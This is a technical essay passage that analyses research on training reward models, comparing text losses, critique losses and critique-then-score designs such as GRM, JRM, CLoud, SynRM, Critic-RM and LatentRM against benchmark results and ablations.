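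4. **Rewrite part of the preference loss.** Put the same expression for $r_\theta$ into a share α of the preference loss. The $Z$ terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt, and the result is the DPO loss.

At this stage the DPO term is only the preference loss in different notation, so only the SFT term adds a new constraint. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the SFT term worked better.

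The Python question illustrates the constraint. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives equal probability to three responses. The correct answer scores 1.2, the wrong one scores 0.4, and a long, flattering non-answer that appears in no training pair mistakenly scores 3.0. The preference loss is 0.371 whatever the non-answer scores. But the best policy gives the non-answer a probability of 81% and the correct answer 13%, so the SFT term is −ln 0.133, or 2.01. Lowering the non-answer's score to 0.4 reduces the term to 0.64. The SFT term can therefore correct the score of a response that is missing from the reward model's training pairs.

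### Where the method departs from the theory

GRM loses this property because it replaces $\pi^*$, which is a function of the scores in the derivation, with a language head that has its own weights. The language head's probability for the correct answer doesn't depend on the scalar head's score for the non-answer. GRM's text loss is the same whether that score is 3.0 or 0.4.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they relax the relationship and argue that the shared hidden states preserve some of it. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the derivation does not support. They chose the separate head because summing over all possible responses to compute $Z$ is impractical.

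One of the tested objectives had no language head. It dropped $Z$ and rewarded high scores for preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, it was no better than the baseline on HHH-Alignment (70.0% against 70.3%) and worse on RewardBench (63.2% against 64.5%). With 400,000, it was slightly better than the baseline on both. These results are weak evidence for or against the original theory, because $Z$ was the part that penalized high scores for other responses.

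It might not have been wise to keep the link exact anyway, for example by computing the reward directly from a language model's probabilities, as DPO does implicitly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses a simplified setting in which such a reward stays at 50% accuracy on unseen responses, while a scalar head on the hidden states can generalize. GRM's looser design may well produce a better reward model, but the adversarial argument no longer explains why.

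Using the preferred responses as the calibration policy also assumes that their average score is zero, which GRM never enforces. Subtracting one constant from every score would satisfy this condition without changing any ranking. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version that avoids the condition by measuring the policy's value relative to the calibration policy's. Enforcing a similar condition during training may do harm. Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter one, penalizing the two scores in each pair for not being centred on zero, and accuracy generally fell as they increased the penalty.

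The more serious concern is that preferred responses may be the wrong standard. When they serve as the calibration policy, the extra term penalizes a reward model if the adversarial policy can find responses that score far higher than they do. This makes sense if the preferred responses are good. But a preferred response is only better than the response it was paired with, and if both are poor, the term also discourages high scores for good answers that the dataset lacks.

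The theory in related work permits a loss on preferred responses but does not single them out. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a general "baseline policy" in the same role. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes calibration as a design choice that, with a fixed dataset, pushes the trained policy towards whichever calibration policy the developer picked. Yang and colleagues also tried generic pretraining text, which gave much of the same gain, particularly with 400,000 pairs.

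### Two earlier experiments

The best evidence for protection may be older than GRM. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted reward models that could learn from small preference datasets. They first trained them on millions of pairs built from sources such as Stack Exchange votes, Reddit votes and reverted Wikipedia vandalism, then fine-tuned them on the smaller dataset. For the first stage they compared four options:

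| First-stage loss | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No first stage | Reference point |
| Preference loss only | Better with very few fine-tuning examples, then worse |
| Text loss only | About the same |
| Both | Consistently better |

The text consisted of the better response in each pair and its context. Training on it alone had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come simply from training on more text. The text loss helped only when combined with the preference loss, which could do harm on its own, as would be expected if the text loss protects what the model already knows.

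Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on the preference loss alone learns "trivial" features, such as length and token frequencies, and that adding the text loss forces it to use more substantial ones. This is still regularization, but it affects which new features the model learns as well as which old ones it keeps. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It also measured accuracy only after a second stage of training, which used both losses in every case.

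In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) weighted the language-modelling and verification losses equally when training the GSM8K verifiers, using an equal mix of the original solutions and the sampled ones that the verifier had to judge. They call the joint objective "a strict improvement" over the verification loss alone.

They reasoned that learning the distribution of solutions better should help a verifier tell good ones from bad, which is a different explanation from protection. Verifiers also did slightly better when they started from the model that had generated the solutions than when they started from the original pretrained model, which fits this reasoning. The random-head explanation also fits badly here, because the scalar head added only two new parameters, which rescaled and shifted the language head's existing output for one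 special token. So the text loss was either preventing some other kind of damage or teaching the verifier something useful about solutions.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have independently replicated GRM on a recent backbone by training the same reward model on the same data with and without the text loss. *BaseReward* is not such a replication, as it uses "GRM" to mean generative reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested two forms of regularization on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the zero-centring penalty and a correction for response length. Neither helped, and their final model used no auxiliary loss. They also trained on 2.8 million pairs, and with that much data the protective view would predict little benefit from a text loss.

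Outside benchmarks include GRM models, but most of them lack matched baselines. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models can judge content regardless of style, comes closest to a controlled comparison. In one domain, the Llama 3 version of GRM averaged 95.9%, against 95.1% for FsfairX. On the hardest comparisons, where the worse response has the more attractive style, GRM led by only 0.35 points. A text loss that kept the model from relying on surface features should have helped most on those comparisons, although both models already scored above 92%.

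*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists three GRM models, based on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which ranked 20th, 23rd and 40th on the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025. The 3-billion-parameter model ranked just ahead of ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, so the smaller model was still competitive for its size. But these models also differ in their training data, so we can't tell from their ranks how much the text loss contributed. The paper's title also suggests a possible drawback, since a loss that preserves what the backbone learned in pretraining may preserve its biases too.

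## The view that critiques teach the model what to look for

On this view, the content of the critiques matters because learning to predict a fault's location and severity requires the model to represent them. If the text loss only protected the backbone, any fluent text would work about as well. The main evidence is JRM, whose critique loss raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on one image-editing benchmark and 4.1 on another. These gains are large, but a stronger model wrote the critiques, and nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on text responses.

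### What a critique adds to a label

Real preference labels carry less than one bit, because annotators make mistakes. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is what would result if each independently picked the worse response 16% of the time. A label with that error rate carries about 0.36 bits about which response is better.

A critique can carry much more information. Suppose that it identifies one of ten kinds of flaw, in one of nine parts of an image, at one of three levels of severity, and that all 270 combinations are equally common. The critique then carries log₂ 270, or 8.1 bits, more than 20 times as much as the noisy label.

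The extra information also makes shortcuts less useful. The length of a response might predict its label, but it doesn't help predict the word "first" in "Index 0 returns the first element". *R-Align* (2026) describes the corresponding failure in generative reward models as "spurious correctness", where the model picks the right response but gives unsound reasons. A loss on the label alone doesn't distinguish such a verdict from a well-founded one.

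Critiques also provide a training signal for longer than labels do. Once the model scores the preferred response 5 points above the other, the gradient on each score is only 0.007, so the label has almost no further effect on training, but parts of the critique may still be hard to predict.

This argument overstates the benefit, because most of the information in a critique is about its wording. A 200-token critique at 1 nat per token contains about 289 bits. If only eight of those bits describe the flaw, most of the text loss trains the model to predict the critic's phrasing. The critique loss alone also does not ensure that the information about the flaw reaches the scalar head.

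Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar problem in grade-school mathematics. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to compute a series of hidden vectors before answering, instead of writing out reasoning steps. When they trained it only on the final answer, its accuracy was at best 18.3%, no better than the 18.7% of a model that answered immediately. They then added a decoder trained to reconstruct each written step from its vector, but accuracy barely changed, at 18.2%.

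Replacing the written steps with vectors a few at a time, while the model still had to write the remaining steps, raised accuracy to 31.2%. Adding the decoder brought it to 34.9%. Predicting text from the hidden vectors therefore helped only once another loss had made the model use those vectors to solve the problem. The parallel with JRM is loose, since GPT-2 still computed the extra vectors at test time, but it suggests that a critique loss needs to be paired with a preference loss that can use what the model learns from critiques.

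### How JRM learns from critiques

JRM's training data come from EditReward-Data, a collection of human judgments of edited images. Yang and colleagues took 200,000 preference samples and had GPT-5 write critiques to match their scores. Each sample has an original image, an edited image, an instruction and a score from 1 to 4.

GPT-5 received separate prompts for the two qualities that JRM scores. For instruction following, it received both images, the instruction and the score. It had to draw a box around every edited region, then justify the score, tagging each region it discussed. In the prompt's example, "Change the cat to a dog and make the grass blue", the dog and the grass are separate regions. A score of 4 means every region is right and the background is intact, a 3 allows one minor flaw, a 2 means a region failed or the background was badly damaged, and a 1 is a complete failure.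 For visual quality, GPT-5 received only the edited image and its score, and had to discuss lighting, physics and artifacts without mentioning the instruction.

These critiques fit the information argument well because they specify which region is wrong, in what way and how badly. However, the visual-quality prompt requires GPT-5 to name a specific minor flaw whenever the score is 3, and gives "slight noise in shadow" as an example. If the human score was too low, or the annotator gave it for some other reason, GPT-5 may invent a flaw, and JRM then learns to predict something that is not in the image.

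The backbone is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters. The ranking loss, which treats each score as a normal distribution, comes from an earlier image reward model, HPSv3. If score $r$ has mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the probability that a judge prefers edit $i$ to edit $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}\right], \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i), \quad r_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_j,\sigma_j)$$

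If two edits have mean scores of 1.2 and 0.4 with no spread, the annotator prefers the higher-scoring edit with the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of 69%. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, that probability drops to about 60%. The loss when the annotator preferred the lower-scoring edit then falls from 1.171 to about 0.91.

Ten passes over 200,000 samples, with 64 samples per update, come to 31,250 updates.

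### What JRM gained

Yang and colleagues tested JRM on EditReward-Bench and on the image-editing part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2). Both benchmarks measure how well a reward model's ranking of edited images matches that of human judges. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

| Model | How it judges | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before reward training | Text | 56.2 | 41.9 |
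| EditScore-8B | Text | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5 | Text | 75.5 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Text | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| EditReward | Scalar | 79.2 | 65.7 |
| Ranking-only baseline | Scalar | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| JRM | Scalar | 85.1 | 69.3 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because those models share a backbone, a dataset and a training recipe. JRM's lead over GPT-5 is less informative because the ranking-only baseline also beat GPT-5, which was not trained on these annotators' preferences.

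The developers also varied the text weight α and kept the other settings fixed:

| α | Text weight ÷ preference weight | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 83.2 | 68.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 85.1 | 69.3 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 84.7 | 70.9 |

Most of the gain comes from having a critique loss at all. Adding one at α = 0.3 raised scores by 4.0 points on EditReward-Bench and 3.1 on MMRB2. Raising α to 0.9 made the critique loss 21 times as heavy relative to the preference loss but added only another 1.5 and 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues reported no weights between 0 and 0.3, so a much lighter critique loss might have been enough.

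The choice of α = 0.7 makes little difference to the conclusion. The sweep uses the same benchmarks as the main results, which may make the chosen setting look slightly better than it is, but every setting with a critique loss beat the baseline by at least three points. The differences between neighbouring settings are harder to interpret, because each figure is an average over five inference seeds on the same trained model, which gives little indication of how much a second training run would differ. The drop from 85.1% to 84.7% could easily be noise.

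Yang and colleagues take the rising accuracy as a sign that the critique loss is more than a regularizer. That is plausible, but the critique loss could instead have helped just by reducing overfitting. If the sweep changed only α, the ranking-only baseline also made ten passes over the preference labels, which is enough for a reward model to overfit.

A fairer baseline would be a ranking-only model whose training stopped after its best pass. It might not close the 5.9-point gap, since the existing baseline already matched EditReward, another team's scalar model trained on the same preferences. Still, some of the gap may come from critiques correcting a problem that the training recipe created.

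### How much came from GPT-5

Any gain from the critiques could also be due to GPT-5 having written them. GPT-5 may encode information about images that is in neither the 8-billion-parameter backbone nor the preference labels, and training on the critiques could transfer it to the reward model.

JRM cannot have improved just by copying GPT-5's rankings, because those rankings were less accurate than the ranking-only baseline's on both benchmarks. But GPT-5 could be good at detecting details, such as a misspelled sign or a missing shadow, and still be bad at weighing them as people do. JRM could then learn which details to detect from GPT-5 and how to weigh them from human preferences. This would still support the view that critiques teach the model what to look for. It would also mean that the method depends on having a critic that detects details better than JRM would on its own, and that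 other ways of transferring this ability might work equally well.

A model can learn a great deal from a stronger one without seeing any of its text. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to reason about generated images before scoring them. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter student to reproduce the larger model's probabilities for each possible score, without showing it the reasoning. The student agreed with human preferences 88.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for its teacher and 74.6% for a model of the student's size trained directly on human scores.

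This transfer used only a few numbers per image and improved accuracy by 14 points. Jin and colleagues had no student that learned from a large teacher without reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much the teacher's reasoning contributed. But it does mean that training on GPT-5's critiques should be compared with training on GPT-5's scores. If the ranking-only baseline had received those scores as additional labels and still performed worse than JRM, the case for critiques would be much stronger. Another test would be to have the 8-billion-parameter model write its own critiques, as Critic-RM does. JRM's developers report neither experiment.

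Human critiques would also avoid the problem, but they may be too brief. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which introduces a multimodal preference dataset, reports no significant improvement from using annotators' short comments as targets for the language head. The model was then trained on expanded versions of those comments. Unlike JRM, this model takes a critique as input when scoring, so the result may not apply to JRM. If it does, it fits the information argument, because a comment such as "wrong colour" adds little information to the label.

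GPT-5 had the human scores when it wrote the critiques, so JRM's training included information from graded labels that the baseline's did not. The preference loss uses only the order of two edits, while a critique that matches a score of 3 also indicates roughly how good the edit is. The extra information can't account for most of the gain, because critiques that GPT-5 wrote without the scores worked nearly as well.

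### The older backbone

EditReward and the published version of JRM use different backbones, so Yang and colleagues retrained JRM with EditReward's backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They compared its results with those that other teams had reported for reward models on that backbone.

| Reward model on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Source of the figures | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore, average of four scores | Published | 72.2 | 60.8 |
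| EditReward | Published | 79.2 | 65.7 |
| JRM | New training run | 83.7 | 68.4 |

JRM beat EditReward by 4.5 and 2.7 points, so its advantage doesn't come only from a newer backbone. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the critique loss, because it includes no ranking-only model trained with JRM's recipe. EditReward's developers may have used a different sample of the preference data, another ranking loss or fewer training passes.

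Filling in the missing row would have required one more training run, which would have used less compute than JRM's because it had no critiques to process. That run would have shown whether the gain from the critique loss appears on a second backbone. The controlled evidence for JRM's benchmark gain comes from one backbone and one dataset.

### Do models that learn to explain also answer better without explaining?

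The idea that training on explanations can improve a model's answers, even when it doesn't write explanations at test time, is older than JRM. In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained small language models to produce both answers and explanations written by a much larger model. A prefix before each question determined which one the small model had to produce. At test time they used only the answer prefix, so the model wrote no explanation, but it still did better than one trained on answers alone. This design is close to JRM's, except that the output is a short text answer instead of a scalar. It also has the same weakness, since the explanations came from a much larger model.

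*Z-Reward* contains a newer example that is closer to reward modelling. One of its baselines follows RewardDance, an earlier method, and learns from explanations that another model wrote after the fact. The baseline apparently gives its score before its explanation, so the explanation can't affect the score. At 9 billion parameters, its agreement with human preferences was 78.2%, compared with 74.6% for a model that learned from scores alone. At 27 billion, the figures were 84.3% and 81.4%.

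Not every measure improved. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.591 to 0.621 in the larger model but fell from 0.494 to 0.434 in the smaller one. Jin and colleagues suggest that explanations helped the smaller model pick the better of two images but not judge how good each one was. RewardDance also frames the scoring task differently, so the explanations may not account for the whole gain. Even so, it is the closest thing to an independent replication of JRM's result.

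*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a vision-language reward model trained to reason at length beat existing baselines on every visual task tested when it scored directly, without written reasoning. This result supports the view only if one of those baselines had the same backbone and preference data but no training in reasoning.

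Comparisons between reasoning and answering directly also depend on whether the model really answers without reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons of this kind. In 16 of them, the model was asked for the answer alone, but nothing stopped it from writing out its reasoning. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, reasoning added 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points over answers that the researchers began for it and cut off after a few words. JRM doesn't have this problem, because its scalar head produces the score before the model could write anything.

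Training a model only to critique can also improve its judgment. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded critiques for leading to better revisions. For each critique, the model that had written the original response produced five revisions. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, compared each revision with the original twice, swapping their order the second time. If the revisions won seven of the ten comparisons, the critique earned 0.7. On new prompts, critiques from a model based on LLaMA-2-7B scored 81.1 out of 100 after training, up from 70.8 before.

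The trained critics also became more accurate on RewardBench, although they weren't trained to choose between two given responses. This gives some support to the view that learning to find flaws improves judgment in general. However, the training did use preferences, since a 72-billion-parameter judge compared the revisions. The critics also gave their RewardBench verdicts as generated text, so the result doesn't show that a scalar head would have benefited.

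### Evidence that explanations can fail to help

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without GPT-3.5 explanations between the question and the answer. With the explanations, accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The losses disappeared when they replaced the explanations with meaningless placeholders of the same length, so the content of the explanations caused them.

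Most of the harm in this experiment probably doesn't apply to JRM. The models wrote an explanation at test time and then based their answer on it. Zhu and colleagues looked at 100 questions that only the model trained with explanations got wrong, and in 75 of them its explanation was illogical or missed the point. JRM's scalar head never reads an explanation, so a bad one can't distort its score.

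In another 23 errors, which are more relevant here, the explanation only restated the question, typically on simple classification tasks with little to explain. A critique loss could fail in a similar way. If two chatbot answers differ mainly in tone, a critique may repeat what they contain and add a word of praise or blame. The loss would then train the model to predict text that carries little more information than the label.

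The most direct negative result comes from work on text. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two responses and give its choice as the first token. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the same model to reason before choosing, which it did only when the prompt contained an extra word. If learning to reason had improved the shared backbone's ability to judge quality, the model's immediate choices should have improved too.

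They hardly changed. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Immediate choice, before learning to reason | Immediate choice, afterwards | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench | 80.1 | 80.2 | 88.2 |
| JudgeBench | 64.4 | 65.1 | 72.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter model's scores for immediate choices changed by only 0.1 points on each benchmark. Both models could reach better verdicts by reasoning, but their immediate judgments did not benefit.

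This is evidence against the idea that better judgment spreads automatically through a shared backbone. It is weaker evidence against JRM because the training was different. The reinforcement learning rewarded the final choice and its format, so the model never had to predict a description of a particular flaw. It also penalized moving too far from the earlier model. Most importantly, the second stage did not train the immediate choice, whereas JRM's preference loss keeps adjusting the scalar head and the backbone as the critique loss changes what the backbone represents.

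### The missing experiment on text

The evidence for critiques therefore comes mainly from image editing, where they may be unusually likely to help. Many flaws in an edited image are visible in one place, and a vision-language backbone has already learned to describe images. A flaw in a long mathematical solution, however, may become apparent only after several steps of calculation. If a single pass through the backbone isn't enough to find the mistake, training on a critique that points to it can't help the score much.

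Nobody seems to have published a test of this view. GRM learns to predict responses, not critiques. Recent text reward models that do learn from critiques, including CLoud, Critic-RM, EnGRICH and Lee and colleagues' LatentRM, also generate critiques before scoring.

Some of these models offer indirect evidence that the content matters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turned human explanations into checklists and rewarded a generative reward model for covering their points as well as for choosing the right response. This worked better than rewarding the choice alone, especially in domains that require complex reasoning. Rewarding only the explanation, however, led the model to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. Learning to describe flaws did not by itself make the model use them in its verdict, even with the description in its context.

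The experiment on text would be straightforward because the datasets already exist. A developer could place the human-written critiques from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, after the score token. One model would train on the preference loss alone, another would add GRM's response loss, and a third would add the critique loss, with the text weight and number of passes tuned separately for each. If the third model were the most accurate, its advantage could not have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

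## The view that a critique must be read to give its full benefit

Critique-then-score models such as CLoud and Critic-RM take much more compute to run than a model that uses a critique loss only in training. The argument for using them is that some judgments need more steps than a single pass through the backbone allows. If so, a model that learns to write critiques but scores without them misses most of their benefit.

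### What a single pass can and cannot do

Llama 3 8B, the smaller of CLoud's two backbones, has 32 layers. Each layer works on the output of the previous one, so a single pass can carry out at most 32 sequential steps before the scalar head produces a score. Writing a critique removes this limit because the model takes each token it writes as new input and runs all 32 layers again, so a 400-token critique allows up to 12,800 sequential steps.

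One of CLoud's published examples asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, and the worse response gives −1. Checking −1 means taking its reciprocal (−1), doubling it (−2), subtracting 1 (−3) and seeing that the result is not −1. A written critique can do this one step at a time, whereas a single forward pass has to complete every step within the model's layers. This check is probably short enough for a single pass, but a long calculation may not be.

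A single pass is less limited than the layer count suggests, though, because it processes all the response's tokens in parallel. If a response shows its working, the backbone can check all the lines at once, each against the one before it. A single pass has difficulty when the judge has to do a long calculation that the response leaves out. Written critiques should therefore help most with mathematics and similar problems, and least with obvious flaws such as a rude tone.

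Writing more steps also doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct. In the reciprocal example, CLoud's critique of the worse response concluded that −1 was the only valid solution. CLoud still gave that response the lower score, −0.0149 against 0.0027, so the correct ranking can't have come from the critique's conclusion. It may have come from the response itself, which the scalar head can also use, or from the critique's less favourable tone.

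### How CLoud learns to score

Ankner and colleagues trained CLoud on pairs of responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, supplied the preference labels. Training has three stages:

1. **Learning to write critiques.** The 405-billion-parameter model critiques every response, and CLoud's backbone and language head learn to predict those critiques.
2. **Replacing the critiques.** CLoud writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these take the place of the larger model's.
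3. **Learning to score.** The developers add a scalar head that reads from the end of the critique. They then train the whole model on the preference loss plus λ times the text loss, using CLoud's own critiques for both.

The second stage is needed because CLoud has only its own critiques at scoring time. To test whether this stage matters, Ankner and colleagues also trained a version on the larger model's critiques throughout. The table gives differences in percentage points, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

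| Test | CLoud minus ranking-only baseline | Larger model's critiques minus CLoud | Larger model's critiques minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 8B | +4.65 | −5.60 | −0.95 |
| RewardBench, 70B | +5.84 | −3.03 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, 8B | +1.84 | −3.31 | −1.47 |
| Best-of-16 win rate, 70B | +0.89 | −1.56 | −0.67 |

Training on the larger model's critiques eliminated the gain in three of the four tests. A scalar head that ignored the critique should not have been so sensitive to which model wrote it, so this is good evidence that CLoud's scores depend on its critiques. It is weaker evidence that the critiques improve the scores, because a head that has learned to rely on good critiques will do badly with poor ones whether or not it needed critiques at all.

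CLoud's gain over the baseline also has more than one possible cause. Ankner and colleagues kept the text loss in the third stage partly so that CLoud could still write critiques and partly "to prevent over-fitting to solely producing reward scores", a reason close to GRM's. They tried λ at 3/4, 1 and 5/4 (a text weight α of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.56) but never at 0, and the baseline had no equivalent of the first stage. Some of the 4.65 and 5.84 points may therefore come from training on critiques, and that part of the gain would remain if CLoud scored without reading them.

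The gains fit the single-pass argument only loosely. CLoud beat the baseline in all four RewardBench categories, including ordinary chat, where long calculations are rare. Ankner and colleagues also had CLoud write up to 16 critiques per response and averaged the scores. This helped only in the reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B. The consistent gains there came on responses of one or two sentences, and on longer responses accuracy began to fall after eight critiques. If CLoud's advantage over the baseline came mostly from the written reasoning, extra critiques should have helped on longer responses too.

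### Reading critiques without learning to write them

SynRM, from *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), reads critiques but has no text loss, which avoids confusing the two causes. It has no language head, so any gain must come from having another model's critique as input.

They trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs, using three backbones and six critics. The table shows the percent accuracy for three of the critics, averaged over RewardBench's four categories.

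| Backbone | No critique | LLaMA 2 7B Chat | Command R+ | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, base | 49.7 | 47.0 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Command 35B, base | 56.5 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 68.0 |
| Command R 35B, already preference-tuned | 69.5 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 70.4 |

(These are plain averages of the published category scores. The paper's text gives larger gains for GPT-4 Turbo on the two base models, 16 and 14 points, which the category scores don't reproduce.)

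Good critiques clearly helped the base models, but the preference-tuned backbone did worse with critiques from five of the six critics and gained less than a point with those from GPT-4 Turbo. Ye and colleagues suggest that it could already judge responses well, which left less for a critique to add. This bears on the view that a critique must be read to give its full benefit, because Command R scored 90.3% on RewardBench's reasoning category in a single pass without critiques, but only 72.8% with Command R+'s critiques.

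The base models' results also call for some caution. Their accuracy in the chat category was between 20% and 25% without critiques, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so something other than a lack of reasoning was wrong. In a separate scaling experiment, chat accuracy rose to about 91% once the training set had 10,000 pairs, and the overall advantage of Command R+'s critiques mostly disappeared by 200,000 pairs. Ye and colleagues estimate that a pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs, but this estimate comes from the smallest training set, where the baseline was weakest.

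### Critic-RM and the value of better critiques

To filter Critic-RM's self-written critiques, Yu and colleagues had its starting model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write ten critiques of each response, each including a grade for the response from 1 to 10. They kept a pair of responses only if the preferred one had the higher average grade. They then improved the critiques by either having the model summarize the ten into new ones or having it rank them and keeping the best two.

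Critic-RM's accuracy also depends on its text weight, which falls from 1 to 0.1 during the second and last pass. Keeping the weight constant lowered accuracy, and so did training the model to score before training it to write critiques. Further passes of critique training brought no clear improvement.

The same paper retrained SynRM and CLoud on the same backbone and preference data, so its comparison is more useful than the original papers' separate results. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

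| Model | 10% of the data | 30% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking-only baseline | 81.5 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| SynRM (reads critiques, no critique loss) | 86.3 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| CLoud (reads critiques, critique loss) | 85.9 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 87.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 87.5 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 |

SynRM and CLoud are never more than 0.4 points apart. Since CLoud has a critique loss and SynRM does not, reading critiques probably accounts for most of CLoud's gain on this backbone. However, SynRM's critiques come from another model and may be better than CLoud's own, which could hide some benefit of the critique loss. The benefits of reading critiques and of the critique loss may also overlap, in which case the loss could still help a model that never reads critiques.

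CLoud's advantage over the baseline is only 1.2 points with all the data, compared with 5.84 in its developers' 70B experiment. That experiment started from a base model, while this one started from an instruction-tuned model. Along with the Command R results, this suggests that critiques add less when the backbone is already a capable judge.

Not all of Critic-RM's larger gain comes from reading critiques. Its filter removes pairs whose labels conflict with the model's own grades, and Yu and colleagues found that removing noisy pairs also improved an ordinary reward model. Without filtering, Critic-RM did poorly, especially on the harder chat prompts. A baseline trained on the filtered pairs would be the right comparison for the 90.5% result.

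With ranked critiques, Critic-RM beat the ranking-only baseline by 10.3 points on safety, 5.1 on hard chat and only 2.6 on reasoning, which is surprising if critiques help mainly by adding reasoning steps. The critique prompts may explain the safety result. For safety questions, the prompt specifies when the better response should and should not refuse, which is close to what RewardBench tests. The baseline had to learn that policy from preference labels.

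Results on less familiar data fit the argument better. On prompts that combine coding and reasoning, the baseline scored 68.3%, the version with summarized critiques 73.2%, and the version with ranked critiques 79.3%. The quality of the critiques therefore made more difference on these prompts than their presence.

### Terse and expanded human notes

*MM-RLHF* gives figures for the short and expanded human notes mentioned earlier. Its reward model writes a critique and reads it when scoring. The paper reports accuracy on 170 pairs and the share of prompts for which the model ranked every pair of responses correctly.

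| Training and scoring | Pairs correct (%) | Prompts fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 75 | 50 |
| Annotators' short notes as training targets | 79 | 57 |
| Notes expanded by GPT-4o as training targets | 85 | 67 |
| As above, but with human notes supplied at scoring time | 93 | 87 |

The short notes improved accuracy by about seven pairs out of 170, which could easily be chance. *MM-RLHF* reports no significant improvement in one place and a consistent 5% improvement in another. The expanded notes gained about 17 pairs over the baseline. GPT-4o was told to add detail but no new judgments, so the fuller wording seems to have made the notes easier to learn from or to use.

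The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of what the model reads, because the trained weights are the same. Replacing the model's own critique with a human note raises accuracy by eight points, so the score depends heavily on the critique. But the annotators who wrote the notes also ranked the responses, and a note may reveal which response its author preferred. The 93% is better understood as the accuracy of a model given part of the answer than as a target for better critics.

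### Where written reasoning helps

The strongest support for the single-pass argument comes from LatentRM (Lee et al., July 2026). It consists of two models that start from the same 4-billion-parameter language model. A generator reads all the candidate responses and writes an evaluation. A scalar model then reads the responses and the evaluation and scores each response.

The scalar model learns from preferences alone. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the log-probability that the scalar model gives to the correct ranking. This makes evaluations that help the scalar model more likely, even if the grades written in them are wrong. Because the two models have separate weights, a text loss can't protect the scalar model's backbone, so any gain from the generator must come through the text.

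Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with an ordinary scalar model and with a "multitask" version, whose generator is rewarded for the accuracy of its own written grades. Despite the name, the multitask version also takes its evaluations as input at scoring time, so it is not an example of a training-only text loss. The table gives Kendall's τ, the rank correlation used earlier to compare scalar and generative models.

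| Test data | Scalar | Multitask | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.673 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| General chat | 0.649 | 0.655 | 0.662 |
| Mathematics | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| Science and code | 0.600 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Adversarial pairs | 0.807 | 0.866 | 0.887 |
| Safety | 0.929 | 0.875 | 0.850 |

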